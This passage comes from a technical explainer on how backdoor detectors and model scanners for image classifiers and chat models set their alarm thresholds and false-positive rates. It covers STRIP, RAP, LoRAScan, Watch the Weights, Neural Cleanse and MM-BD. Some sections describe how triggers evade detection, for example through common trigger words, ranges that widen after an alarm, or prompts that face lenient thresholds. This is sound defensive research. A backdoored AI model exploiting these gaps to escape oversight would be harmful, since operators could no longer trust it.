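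| Task and type of network | 5% | 3% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, recurrent | 0.65% | 2.05% | 7.10% | 19.9% |
| Complaints, recurrent | 1.30% | 3.50% | 19.6% | 36.9% |
| Complaints, convolutional | 0.05% | 0.15% | 6.10% | 13.1% |
| Spoken digits, convolutional on raw sound | 2.40% | 3.55% | 5.35% | 8.05% |
| Spoken digits, convolutional on spectrograms | 4.65% | 5.45% | 7.75% | 9.25% |

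At a preset of 3%, the detector missed 1.1% of triggered texts and 3.55% of triggered recordings, according to the paper's headline figures. Both are on the favourable side. The 1.1% matches the average for two of the three text models (2.05% and 0.15%), and including the third raises it to 1.9%. The 3.55% is for only one of the two audio models and leaves out recordings in which the trigger didn't work. Including them would raise it to 5.30%, though leaving them out is reasonable because a trigger that doesn't work does no harm.

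The choice of preset false-positive rate (FPR) matters much more here than it did for images. For the recurrent model trained on complaints, lowering the FPR from 3% to 1% raised the share of triggered inputs that the detector missed from 3.5% to 19.6%, because the clean and triggered scores overlap.

A better perturbation can reduce the overlap. For the film reviews, Gao and colleagues first drew replacement words from both positive and negative reviews, and the detector missed 10.3% of triggered reviews at a preset false-positive rate of 3%. When they drew the words only from reviews with the opposite sentiment to the model's prediction, it missed 2.05%.

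These are test-set thresholds, so the FPRs equal the presets by construction. The tests of the next detector used fresh clean inputs.

### One added word

In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) replaced the many perturbed copies with a single added word. They chose a rare word and adjusted its embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) until adding the word to clean positive reviews moderately lowered the model's probability of "positive". A negative review with a trigger is also labeled "positive", but adding the word hardly changes the probability of "positive" because the trigger dominates the prediction. The score is the drop in probability, and a small drop is suspicious.

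The threshold is again an empirical percentile. For example, if 1% of the clean positive reviews in the validation set have a drop of less than 0.06, a preset FPR of 1% puts the threshold at 0.06. Yang and colleagues used presets of 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 5%.

The detector checks only texts that receive one protected label, the one an attacker would want, such as "positive" for reviews or "inoffensive" for comments. Its false-positive rate is therefore the share of clean texts with that label that it flags. If half of all clean reviews are positive, a 1% false-positive rate means false alarms on 0.5% of all clean reviews.

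Yang and colleagues tested three kinds of attack on each of five text datasets. With the FPR preset at 1%, the detector flagged between 0.73% and 1.61% of fresh clean texts. It missed at most 1.35% of triggered texts in 14 of the 15 tests and 9.67% in the other. The highest FPRs occurred on one dataset of online comments, where STRIP also exceeded its preset, flagging 1.4% to 1.5% of clean texts. The validation comments were probably not quite typical of the test comments.

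STRIP missed between 1.1% and 88% of the triggered texts in these experiments. One reason is that the attacks inserted a single word or sentence, whereas the STRIP-ViTA tests used triggers of seven and ten separate words. If the detector replaces 70% of the words in each copy, a one-word trigger survives in only 30% of the copies. The good results for text in 2019 therefore depended partly on the long triggers.

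### A separate threshold for each class

A detector can generalize RAP's protected label by setting a separate threshold for each class the model can predict. A single threshold can give the right FPR on average while the FPR differs widely between classes.

Suppose low scores are suspicious and there are equally many clean images of cats and dogs. The cats' scores have a mean of 0.5 and the dogs' a mean of 1.0, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. A common threshold with an overall false-positive rate of 5% lies at about 0.37 and flags 10% of the cats and practically none of the dogs. Now suppose a trigger makes the model predict "dog" and the triggered image scores 0.6. The image passes the common threshold, even though its score is four standard deviations below the dogs' mean. A separate 5% threshold for dogs would be about 0.84, so the detector would catch the image.

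*TED-LaST* sets its thresholds this way. To score an image, it ranks a set of clean images at each layer of the network by how close their activations are to the new image's, and records the rank of the closest image from the predicted class. A clean image of a dog should be close to other dog images in most layers, but a cat image with a trigger that makes the network predict "dog" may start out close to cats and move close to dogs only in later layers.

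The detector gives more weight to layers that separate the classes well. A statistical model for each class then combines the weighted ranks into one anomaly score. The threshold for a class is the score that 5% of its clean images exceed, so with 200 clean images per class, ten score above it.

The paper reports precision *P*, the share of alarms that are correct, and the F1 score *F*, which combines precision with the TPR. Because the tests used 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean images, these determine both error rates:

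TPR = *PF* / (2*P* − *F*) and FPR = TPR × (1 − *P*) / *P*.

For a CIFAR-10 attack that makes the network's internal representations of triggered images resemble those of clean ones, the precision *P* is 0.940 and the F1 score *F* is 0.937, which gives a TPR of 93.4% and an FPR of 6.0%. Across two attacks of this kind on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the TPR ranges from 91% to 99.9% and the FPR from 3.9% to 6.0%, so the preset FPR of 5% held fairly well on new images.

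By the same calculation, STRIP flagged 4.5% of the triggered images and 5.0% of the clean ones in the first of these tests. Its FPR was as low as TED-LaST's, but its score no longer distinguished the two groups.

TED, the predecessor of TED-LaST, learned what is normal from all classes together. It caught 57% of the triggered images in that test at an FPR of 8.1%. Some of TED-LaST's improvement may come from its new weighting of layers. But in an experiment that isolated the effect of the classes, detection was best when the detector learned only from clean images of the predicted class, and adding even one unrelated class made detection clearly worse.

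Setting a separate threshold for each class requires more clean data. At 200 images per class, CIFAR-10 needs 2,000 images for its ten classes and GTSRB needs 8,600 for its 43 traffic signs. The method also only works with a fixed list of classes, which a chat model doesn't have.

### Activation spikes in adapters

*LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) protects chat models that use adapters made by strangers. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises a language model for some task, and thousands are available to download. It attaches to the model at many sites, and at each one it compresses the model's activations through a bottleneck and then expands them again.

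A trigger tends to produce a sharp spike in the bottleneck at one or a few tokens of the prompt. If *M* is the largest activation over the prompt's tokens and *ā* is the average, the score for a site is

*s* = *M* log(1 + *M*/*ā*).

With natural logarithms, a peak activation of 10 and an average of 2 give a score of 17.9. If every token has an activation of 10, the score is only 6.9, so the score is higher when activation is concentrated on a few tokens, as well as when it is larger.

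The calibration set is 40 clean prompts from a general collection of instructions. The detector keeps the 5% of sites whose scores vary least over these prompts. It expresses each site's score as a number of standard deviations from that site's clean mean, then averages over the sites.

The detector caught 98.5% of triggered prompts at an FPR of 3.4% with the selected sites, compared with 81.2% at 2.3% with all the sites. These are averages over 75 backdoored adapters for five language models, with 12,475 triggered and 12,475 clean test prompts.

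The threshold is the median of the 40 clean scores plus 4.45 times their median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median. If clean scores were normally distributed, 4.45 MADs would equal three standard deviations, and about 0.13% of clean prompts would exceed the threshold. The measured false-positive rate of 3.4% is about 25 times that.

The detector's FPR of 3.4% may be acceptable, but it is far above the nominal 0.13%, and a user who relied on the nominal figure would be badly misled. The real distribution may have a heavier tail than a normal one, and the clean test prompts may differ from the general instructions used for calibration. The detector also uses the same 40 prompts to choose the sites, standardise their scores and set the threshold. Some sites probably qualify because they happened to vary little on those prompts, so fresh prompts will look more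 unusual than they are. Using separate prompts to set the threshold would remove the problem caused by this reuse.

### The range of normal traffic

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) sets the threshold at the most extreme values seen in ordinary use. Its detector requires the weights of both the suspect model and the base model it was fine-tuned from. A singular value decomposition of the difference between them finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights. The detector monitors 20 of these directions for each of two weight matrices in nearly every layer.

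For each token, the detector measures how closely the model's activation aligns with each direction. It records the lowest and highest alignment seen so far for each direction, and raises an alarm if a new conversation falls outside any of these ranges. Calibration uses about 50,000 conversations, two-thirds of them from a collection of real users' chats.

If a new clean conversation is no different in kind from the *n* − 1 earlier ones, each of the *n* conversations is equally likely to have the highest value in a given direction, so the new one sets a record high with probability 1/*n*. It sets a record low with the same probability, so with *t* directions the FPR is at most about 2*t*/*n*.

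For the 32-layer models in these tests, *t* is about 1,160, so 45,000 conversations give an FPR limit of about 5%. The detector keeps separate ranges for the user's and the assistant's words, which doubles the limit to 10%. The measured FPR on later conversations was far lower, averaging 0.2% to 0.7% depending on the type of backdoor. The limit is higher because it adds up the false alarms from all the directions as if they never coincided, but one unusual conversation often falls outside the range in several directions at once. On 1,000 prompts from a different collection of chats, the FPR for individual models reached 1.3%.

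For eight of the nine types of backdoor, the detector flagged 93% to 100% of triggered prompts before the model began to answer. The exception was a backdoor with three alternative triggers, two of which were the ordinary words "2024" and "OpenAI". The detector flagged 27% of its triggered prompts before the model began to answer and 67% once it had answered. These words were common in the calibration chats, so the range of normal values already included their effect. When Zhong and Raghunathan retrained the backdoor with unusual trigger words, the two rates rose to 53% and 70%, so the presence of trigger words in the calibration chats explains only part of the weakness.

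An often-quoted range of detection rates, 56% to 100%, comes from an earlier version of the paper. The 56% was the average for a group of models trained on poor data, which often gave incoherent answers. After these models were retrained on better data, the detector caught every triggered prompt for that type of backdoor.

A threshold based on a range is more vulnerable to contamination than one based on a percentile. One triggered conversation among 45,000 can stretch the range enough that the detector misses the trigger from then on. With a threshold at the 1st percentile of 2,000 inputs, a single triggered input only shifts the threshold from the 20th lowest clean score to the 19th.

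The detector also keeps updating its range during use. After an alarm, it widens the range to include the conversation that caused it, so a second conversation with the same trigger may pass. The published rates are for a trigger's first appearance, so the operator has to act on the first alarm.

| Detector | Score | Clean data | Threshold rule | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Entropy over blended copies | Held-out images | Normal fit, 1% | 98.2–100% | 1% (preset) |
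| STRIP-ViTA, text | Entropy over copies with replaced words | Clean test texts | Percentile, 3% | 96.5–99.9% | 3% (by construction) |
| RAP | Drop in probability after adding a word | Validation texts with the protected label | Percentile, 1% | 90.3–100% | 0.7–1.6% |
| TED-LaST | Ranks of neighbours across layers | 200 images per class | Percentile for each class, 5% | 91–99.9% | 3.9–6.0% |
| LoRAScan | Activation spikes in an adapter | 40 prompts | Median + 4.45 MAD | 98.5% | 3.4% |
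| Watch the Weights | Alignment with weight changes | About 50,000 chats | Lowest and highest values seen | 27–100% of prompts | 0.2–0.7% |

The rows describe different models and attacks, so they don't rank the detectors.

### Deciding at once

A per-input detector has to check each input while somebody waits for the model's answer. On the traffic-sign classifier, STRIP took 6.1 milliseconds to make and classify ten blends, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction. Using fewer blends saves time but makes the average entropy noisier, which spreads out the clean scores, so the threshold has to be further from their mean to keep the same FPR. Gao and colleagues suggest adding blends until the spread of the clean scores stops shrinking, which happened at about ten for this model.

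Later methods are faster because they compute less. RAP needs two predictions per text, while STRIP needs one more than the number of copies it makes of the text. LoRAScan runs the model once over the prompt and takes about 30 milliseconds. BEAT took 163 milliseconds in the same tests because it has to generate several answers.

Waiting longer can also provide more evidence, as in the rise from 27% to 67% for the three-trigger backdoor. But if a service displays each word as the model writes it, the user will already have seen the answer when an alarm is raised at the end.

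The detector also can't use inputs that arrive later. Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on a backdoor that responds to its trigger only in images from seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The scores of triggered and clean images overlapped, so STRIP could not reliably judge a single image. Across 2,000 images of each kind, however, the two distributions had visibly different shapes. A detector could use such a difference only if it judged inputs in batches instead of answering immediately.

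The hardest constraint may be that one threshold has to work for very different kinds of clean input. LoRAScan's false-positive rate ranged from 0.2% to 7.3% across model and task combinations, even though each adapter had its own threshold. The lowest rates were mostly on harmful requests without a trigger, and the highest were in tests of a backdoor that inserts negative remarks.

BEAT achieved a perfect TPR in its original tests, but those tests used only 100 short clean prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan calibrated it on a more varied mix of conversations and tested it on five models with a backdoor that switches off refusals. At an FPR of 2%, it caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts, depending on the model. Even at an FPR of 10%, the range was 2% to 98%.

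Some ordinary instructions change BEAT's score as sharply as a real trigger would. BEAT attaches the user's prompt to a harmful question, and if the prompt asks for a summary of the passage above, the model writes a harmless summary instead of refusing. A threshold that lets these prompts through therefore also lets through many attacks.

Separate thresholds for short questions and for instructions about pasted text might help, as separate thresholds for cats and dogs do. But each threshold would need its own clean data, and an attacker could put the trigger in whichever kind of prompt has the most lenient threshold.

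## How does a model scanner turn an anomaly index into a verdict?

A per-input detector can compare a new input with hundreds or thousands of clean ones, but someone who scans a model often has no clean models to compare it with. Many scanners therefore compare the model's classes with one another. If an attacker has tied a backdoor to one class, that class should differ from the others, and the anomaly index measures by how much.

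*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) introduced this approach for image classifiers. Later scanners have changed both the statistic and the cut-off, often because Neural Cleanse raised too many false alarms.

### The smallest trigger for every class

To make a clean model label every image as a stop sign, someone would have to change a large part of each image. If a model has a backdoor for that label with a 16-pixel trigger, changing those 16 pixels is enough. The smallest change that works for the attacker's target class is therefore no larger than the trigger, while other classes usually need a much larger change.

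Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change separately for each class *t*. It uses a pattern Δ of colours and a mask *m*, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The altered image is

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ,

so the pattern replaces a pixel completely where the mask is 1 and leaves it alone where the mask is 0. Over a set of clean images, the scanner adjusts *m* and Δ to minimise

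loss(*t*, *f*(*x*′)) + λ‖*m*‖₁.

The loss is small when the model *f* labels the altered images as *t*. The L1 norm ‖*m*‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced. The scanner adjusts the weight λ during the search so that more than 99% of the altered images get the label *t*.

The reconstructed trigger doesn't have to match the attacker's. For one backdoored traffic-sign model, the reconstruction had a size of 14.7, close to the attacker's 16. For a face-recognition model, the reconstruction had a size of only 311, while the attacker's trigger was 3,481. The scanner can still identify the target class because it only has to find an unusually small trigger that works.

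### From trigger sizes to an anomaly index

Suppose a model has seven classes, and the sizes of their reconstructed triggers are 16, 52, 58, 61, 64, 70 and 79. The median is 61. The distances from the median are 45, 9, 3, 0, 3, 9 and 18, and their median, the MAD, is 9.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) barely changes when one value becomes extreme, and it remains useful as long as the attacker has targeted well under half of the classes. The standard deviation would be a poor choice because the outlier inflates it, so among ten values, none can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is.

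A constant factor converts the MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation σ. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within one MAD of the median, so a quarter lie above that range and three quarters lie below its upper end. Therefore

Φ(MAD/σ) = 0.75, which gives MAD = 0.6745σ and σ = 1.4826 × MAD.

The anomaly index of a class is the distance of its trigger size from the median, divided by 1.4826 × MAD. For the class with a trigger size of 16, the index is 45/13.3, or about 3.4. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. It classifies the model as backdoored if it flags any class.

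The sample output released with the method shows the calculation on a backdoored traffic-sign model with 43 classes. The median trigger size is 64.47, the MAD is 13.24 and class 33 has a trigger of size 16.12. The index is

(64.47 − 16.12)/13.24 = 3.65.

The printed MAD already includes the factor 1.4826 (the raw value is 8.93), so applying the factor again would lower the index to 2.46.

Trigger sizes can't be negative, so the index has a maximum, which in this model is 4.87, for a trigger of size 0. If the sizes vary so much that twice the scaled MAD exceeds the median, the scanner can't flag any class.

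*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* proves that the index also fails for models with two classes. The median lies halfway between the two trigger sizes, so both sizes are the same distance from it, and that distance is the MAD. The index is therefore always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, and Neural Cleanse passes every two-class model, with or without a backdoor.

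### How many clean models exceed the cut-off of 2?

Wang and colleagues write that a value with an index above 2 has a probability of more than 95% of being an outlier. But 95% is the share of a normal distribution that lies within two standard deviations of its centre, not the probability that a flagged class has a backdoor. It also applies to a single class, while the verdict on the model depends on the most extreme of all its classes.

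Suppose the trigger sizes in a clean model are independent draws from a normal distribution whose median and MAD are known exactly. Each class then has a 2.3% chance of lying more than two standard deviations below the median. For a model with *K* classes, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − (1 − 0.0228)^*K*.

The chance of wrongly flagging a clean model is 21% with ten classes and 63% with 43. To hold this whole-model FPR at a chosen level α, the chance of wrongly flagging each class must be 1 − (1 − α)^(1/*K*), where *K* is the number of classes, so the cut-off rises with *K*.

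| Classes | Clean models flagged at a cut-off of 2 | Cut-off for 5% FPR | Cut-off for 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17% | 2.49 | 3.02 |
| 10 | 21% | 2.57 | 3.09 |
| 43 | 63% | 3.04 | 3.50 |
| 1,283 | almost 100% | 3.94 | 4.32 |

A higher cut-off can miss backdoors. The traffic-sign model's index of 3.65 exceeds even the 1% cut-off for 43 classes. But Wang and colleagues also tested a backdoored model that recognises 1,283 people, and its index was about 3.9, just below the 5% cut-off for that many classes.

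None of the three assumptions behind the table is quite true:

- **Independence.** All the trigger sizes come from the same network and largely the same clean images.
- **Normality.** Sizes can't fall below zero, which shortens the lower tail and reduces false alarms. Pairs of similar classes have the opposite effect, because a small change is enough to turn one into the other.
- **A well-estimated MAD.** With ten classes, the standard error of the MAD is roughly a third of its value. With 43 it is still nearly a fifth.

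The last problem is easiest to see with three classes, where the false-positive rate can be computed exactly. If the sizes are independent and normal, and the scanner estimates the median and MAD from those three sizes, it flags 23% of clean models, compared with the 6.7% given by the formula above.

For the face-recognition models, which have 1,283 classes, the calculation predicts about 29 flagged classes in a clean model, but Wang and colleagues found none in theirs. In the backdoored version, the scanner flagged the real target but also wrongly flagged 23 clean classes. Those 23 aren't false positives in the per-model sense, because the model did have a backdoor. Wang and colleagues consider them harmless, since these classes are easier to attack and a repair can cover them too. In a clean model, however, wrongly flagged classes could lead a buyer to reject it.

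In the original tests on six pairs of models, the cut-off of 2 classified every model correctly. Every backdoored model had an index above 3, and every clean one had an index below 2. But six clean models are too few to rule out even a fairly high false-positive rate.

Later tests included more clean models. In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026) ran Neural Cleanse on ten clean models for each of four datasets.

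| Dataset | Classes | Calculated FPR | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 10 | 21% | 3 of 10 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 21% | 1 of 10 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 63% | 7 of 10 |
| CelebA (faces) | 8 | 17% | 1 of 10 |

The calculation predicts about 12 false alarms among the 40 models, and the scanner raised 12. Such close agreement must be partly luck, given the assumptions, but it supports the claim that the cut-off of 2 produces false alarms because the scanner applies it to many classes. For traffic signs, Neural Cleanse flagged 79% of the backdoored models and 70% of the clean ones, so an alarm was almost no evidence of a backdoor.

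Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, tested four variants of Neural Cleanse on 25 clean CIFAR-10 models, all with a cut-off of 2. The standard variant flagged 16% of the models, a variant that measured triggers by a different norm flagged 28%, and one with a smaller λ flagged 24%. The fourth variant, which required the reconstructed trigger to work on only 50% of images instead of 80%, flagged 4%. The false-positive rate therefore depends on the search settings as well as the cut-off.

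### Small triggers in clean models

Correcting for the number of classes cannot remove some false alarms, because a clean model may have a class with a very small trigger. Pasting a dog's nose onto pictures of cats can make a classifier label them as dogs, although nobody planted a backdoor. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) describes a clean traffic-sign model from the TrojAI competition in which two classes had similar symbols. A small patch resembling one symbol made the model classify signs of the other class as signs with that symbol. Neural Cleanse and ABS, the scanner that stimulates individual neurons, both reported a backdoor.

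K-Arm, the scanner from that paper, uses symmetry to distinguish naturally similar classes from a planted backdoor. If cats and dogs are merely similar, a small patch can turn dogs into cats about as easily as cats into dogs. With a planted backdoor that turns class A into class B, the reverse change usually needs a much larger patch. K-Arm therefore searches in both directions and treats a pair as more suspicious when one direction needs a much larger patch than the other. It uses this test only for backdoors that affect one source class, because natural similarity is rarely confused with a trigger that works on images from every class.

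In the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), Reese and colleagues describe a related method, Ex-Ray, which takes triggers reconstructed by another scanner and looks for a similar symmetry among the model's neurons. They found that natural features of this kind were common in the second round of the competition, where the model builders had not used adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed images).

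Raising the cut-off also does not help when clean and backdoored models have similar indices. Xiang and colleagues found that when the backdoor worked on images from only one class, the largest indices of clean and backdoored models overlapped so much that no cut-off would separate them.

*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports a similar difficulty with backdoors that become active only after the model is compressed. A cut-off of 2 sometimes caused very high FPRs, so the paper switched to AUROC. It also reports detection rates with the FPR limited to at most 10%. At that limit, no backdoors were detected in 9 of 36 attack settings, and average detection rates were between 17% and 35%, depending on the attack and the type of compression.

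### A p-value for the most extreme statistic

Xiang and colleagues replaced the anomaly index with a p-value that accounts for the number of comparisons. For each pair of source class *s* and target class *t*, their scanner looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the model label at least 80% of the images from *s* as *t*. With ten classes, there are 90 such pairs. The scanner takes the reciprocal of each perturbation's size, so suspicious pairs have large values.

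The scanner then fits a distribution to the values that it can assume are clean. If the attacker has chosen one target class, at most nine pairs involve the backdoor, so the scanner sets aside the nine largest values and fits a Gamma distribution to the other 81. A Gamma distribution covers only positive numbers and has a long upper tail. If *G*(*r*) is the share of this distribution below *r*, the p-value of the largest value is

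*p* = 1 − *G*(*r*_max)^90.

Raising *G*(*r*_max) to the power of 90 gives the probability that all 90 values in a clean model would fall below *r*_max, if they were independent. If 99.9% of the fitted distribution lies below the largest value, the p-value is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰, or 8.6%, because there were 90 chances to produce a value that large. The scanner raises an alarm when *p* is below 0.05, which requires *G*(*r*_max) to exceed 99.943%. The same threshold of 0.05 applies to a model with 43 classes, because the formula includes the number of pairs.

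The 81 smallest values lack the upper tail, so an ordinary fit, which would treat them as a complete sample, would make the distribution too narrow. Xiang and colleagues instead fit the distribution conditional on each value being below the smallest of the nine they set aside. They then use the same parameters for the full distribution.

Fitting all 90 values at once lowered the detection rates from 92–100% to 44–52%, because the backdoored pairs stretched the fitted distribution and no longer looked unusual.

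With the threshold at 0.05, all five versions of the scanner classified all 25 clean CIFAR-10 models as clean. They detected 92% to 100% of the models whose backdoor affected one source class, while Neural Cleanse, which looks for a trigger that works on every class, detected 16% to 64%. The comparison favours the new scanner because these attacks used faint perturbations of the kind it searches for.

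If the p-values were accurate, a threshold of 0.05 would flag 5% of clean models. A scanner with a true FPR of 5% would still pass all 25 clean models 28% of the time, so passing all 25 doesn't show that the real rate is lower. A threshold of 0.2 is more informative. It should have flagged about five of the 25, but the scanner's five versions flagged between zero and two. Xiang and colleagues explain that few values from clean models lay in the Gamma distribution's long upper tail, so the p-values came out too high and fewer models fell below the threshold.

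### MM-BD and the missing largest value

*MM-BD* (2022) describes a scanner that uses a similar p-value but needs no clean images. For each class, it searches all possible images for the one with the largest margin, which is the class's score minus the highest score of any other class. A backdoor's target class tends to have an unusually large maximum margin because the training data repeat the same trigger many times. The model overfits to the trigger, which raises the target's score and lowers all the others.

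A linear classifier shows why the margin grows. Suppose the classifier scores each training image's label at least τ above every other class. It then scores *s* at least τ above *t* on a clean image from class *s*. When the trigger is added to that image and the label is changed to *t*, the classifier must score *t* at least τ above *s*. The trigger alone must therefore change the difference between the two scores by at least 2τ.

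The scanner fits a Gamma distribution to the margins of every class except the one with the largest margin, *r*_max. It then computes the p-value 1 − *H*(*r*_max)^(*K* − 1), where *H* is the fitted distribution and *K* is the number of classes, and raises an alarm if the p-value is below 0.05. According to the paper, the p-value is uniformly distributed for clean models, which would make the false-positive rate exactly 5%.

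That can't be quite right, because every clean model also has a largest margin, and leaving it out makes the fitted distribution too narrow. MM-BD, as described, doesn't apply the correction that Xiang and colleagues used.

The effect can be large. Suppose clean models have ten classes, with margins drawn independently from an exponential distribution, the simplest Gamma distribution. If the scanner estimates the mean from the nine smaller margins and applies the 0.05 rule, it flags 17% of such models.

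Real margins have a different distribution, so the actual rate may be higher or lower. But Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025) note in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* that MM-BD has a high false-positive rate on datasets with few classes. With few classes, the omission matters more and the fit uses very few numbers.

Some clean models would cause false alarms even with a perfect fit. *MM-BD* mentions models trained on very unbalanced data and models with a class whose images all share a distinctive feature, which can act as an "intrinsic" backdoor.

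The method fits a distribution to the suspect model's own classes because it assumes that the defender has no clean models for the same task. A defender who had such models could set a threshold directly from their scores, as certified scanners do.

### Cut-offs tuned on labelled models

ABS and K-Arm use fixed cut-offs instead of comparing classes within a model. ABS uses a cut-off of 88% for the success rate of its reconstructed trigger. K-Arm uses a cut-off for the size of the smallest trigger it finds, set at 300 for the TrojAI models and 350 for models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

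K-Arm's rule suits its search. Most classes never get a fully optimised trigger, so their trigger sizes wouldn't give a reliable median or MAD. A full Neural Cleanse scan of one ImageNet model took more than 55 hours. K-Arm instead begins with two rounds of optimisation for each candidate class, then concentrates on whichever trigger is shrinking fastest or is already small. It sometimes picks a class at random, in case the backdoor's target class looked unpromising at first. The search ends when it finds a small enough trigger or runs out of time.

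A fixed cut-off works for two-class models and remains usable when many classes are backdoored, but the right cut-off in pixels depends on the size of the images. The traffic-sign model above takes images of 32 by 32 pixels, and its typical clean class has a trigger size of 64, so K-Arm's cut-off of 300 would make nearly every such model look backdoored. Three of Wang and colleagues' backdoored face-recognition models take images of 224 by 224 pixels. Their reconstructed triggers had sizes of about 171, 311 and 574, so a cut-off of 300 would have caught only the first.

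The defender therefore needs labelled clean and backdoored models similar to the one being scanned to choose the cut-off. TrojAI gave its competitors more than 1,000 labelled models in each round, but a buyer with one model from an unknown supplier has no such set. The FPR is also known only for models similar to those used in tuning. In Pasini and colleagues' tests, ABS flagged 2 of the 10 clean CIFAR-10 models but 1 of the 30 clean models for the other datasets.

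### A chi-squared quantile for model updates

Owners who update their own model have a better reference because they can compare the new version with the previous one. Pasini and colleagues built MIST to test whether an update changed the model more than a clean update would.

To learn what clean updates look like, MIST repeatedly splits the trusted training data into two halves. It trains a model on one half and fine-tunes it on the other. For each class, it records a histogram of the signals in a late layer before and after fine-tuning and measures the distance between the two histograms. Each practice update thus produces a list of distances, one per class. From 15 such lists MIST estimates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the distances vary and how they vary together. For a new update with distances *x*, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance

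*D*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ).

This measures how far *x* lies from the mean, giving less weight to deviations in directions where clean updates often vary. If the distances are normally distributed and μ and Σ are known, *D*² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per class. MIST sets its threshold at the 99.9th percentile, which is 29.6 for ten classes and 77.4 for 43. The nominal FPR is therefore 0.1% per model, whatever the number of classes.

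Fifteen practice updates are too few to estimate the covariance matrix well. With 43 classes, the ordinary estimate can't be inverted. With ten classes it can, but more than half of clean updates would exceed the threshold if the distances were normally distributed. Pasini and colleagues therefore use shrinkage, which makes the estimate more stable by pulling it towards a simpler matrix. With shrinkage, however, the chi-squared formula no longer guarantees an FPR of 0.1%.

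After a single update, MIST flagged 89% of 320 backdoored models and none of 40 clean ones. The researchers then added another clean update before the one under test, without recomputing the reference, and MIST flagged 6 of 40 clean models. That is 15%, or 150 times the nominal rate of 0.1%. The practice updates represented only one step of fine-tuning, and these models had drifted further from their starting point. Recomputing the reference could correct this if the owner has enough trusted data from the later updates.

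### Putting scanners at a common 5% FPR

Mirzaei and colleagues set out to compare scanners at the same FPR when they tested their own, TRODO, against several others.

TRODO takes images unlike the model's training data, changes each one slightly to make the model more confident, and measures the average increase in confidence, which tends to be larger for backdoored models. To set the threshold, Mirzaei and colleagues fit a normal distribution to a clean model's scores on individual images and choose a value that the largest of 50 scores would have a 5% chance of exceeding. This 5% applies to images scored by one clean model, so it doesn't determine the share of clean models that TRODO flags.

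Mirzaei and colleagues describe two ways of reaching a 5% FPR with the rival scanners. They used a 95% confidence level for Neural Cleanse, PT-RED (the usual name for Xiang and colleagues' scanner) and UMD, another scanner that compares pairs of classes. For ABS and K-Arm, whose thresholds depend on labelled models, they adjusted the thresholds to keep the FPR at 5%.

For each of five image datasets, the main test used 160 clean and 160 backdoored models. In one version, the trigger sent every image to a single target class ("all-to-one"). In the other, the target depended on the image's original class ("all-to-all"). The main results give only accuracy, which for groups of equal size is the average of the TPR and 1 minus the FPR.

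A scanner with an FPR of 5% therefore has an accuracy of at least 47.5%, even if it misses every backdoor. The table shows the average accuracies and what they imply.

| Scanner | Accuracy, all-to-one | TPR this implies if the FPR was 5% | Accuracy, all-to-all | Lowest FPR compatible with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 55.0% | 15% | 23.1% | 54% |
| ABS | 63.1% | 31% | 30.4% | 39% |
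| PT-RED | 52.0% | 9% | 31.8% | 36% |
| K-Arm | 65.0% | 35% | 54.2% | 0% |
| UMD | 75.4% | 56% | 76.1% | 0% |

Three of the five scanners score below 47.5% on all-to-all attacks, so their FPR must be above 5%. A scanner with a 5% FPR would score 47.5% even if it missed every backdoor. All-to-all attacks are hard for Neural Cleanse because most classes become targets and none stands out, which explains a low TPR but not a score below 47.5%.

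One likely cause is that a 95% confidence level doesn't produce a 5% FPR. For Neural Cleanse, 95% confidence normally means an anomaly index cut-off of 2, which gives a calculated FPR of 21% for ten classes and 63% for 43 classes. But 21% is still too low to explain the results on the two ten-class datasets, where the accuracies imply FPRs of at least 47% and 50%. Some other problem must have affected the scores or the way the researchers counted them.

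The all-to-one results are therefore also hard to interpret. A clean model has no trigger, so it is neither all-to-one nor all-to-all, and a scanner's FPR should be similar in both tests. If Neural Cleanse also had an FPR of at least 54% in the all-to-one test, its accuracy of 55% would mean a TPR of at least 64%, not 15%.

TRODO had the highest average accuracy in both tests, at 90.7% and 87.5%. Its all-to-one accuracy of 90.7% is compatible with any FPR from 0% to 18.6%, so we can't tell from it how TRODO performs at a 5% FPR. On five rounds of TrojAI image classifiers, TRODO was less accurate than K-Arm in three rounds and more accurate in the other two.

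With 160 clean models for each dataset, the researchers could have set each scanner's threshold so that exactly eight of them scored above it, a false-positive rate of 5%. A buyer couldn't reproduce thresholds chosen on the test set, but the scanners' TPRs would have been comparable.

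## What can a clean calibration set guarantee, and how large must it be?

If exactly 5% of the clean calibration cases score above a threshold, the FPR on new clean cases usually won't be exactly 5%, because a different sample would have given a different threshold. But if the new clean cases come from the same source as the calibration set, we can bound the FPR with a short counting argument, whatever the distribution of the scores. This argument is the core of conformal prediction, a statistical method that adds error guarantees to the output of any model.

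### Counting ranks

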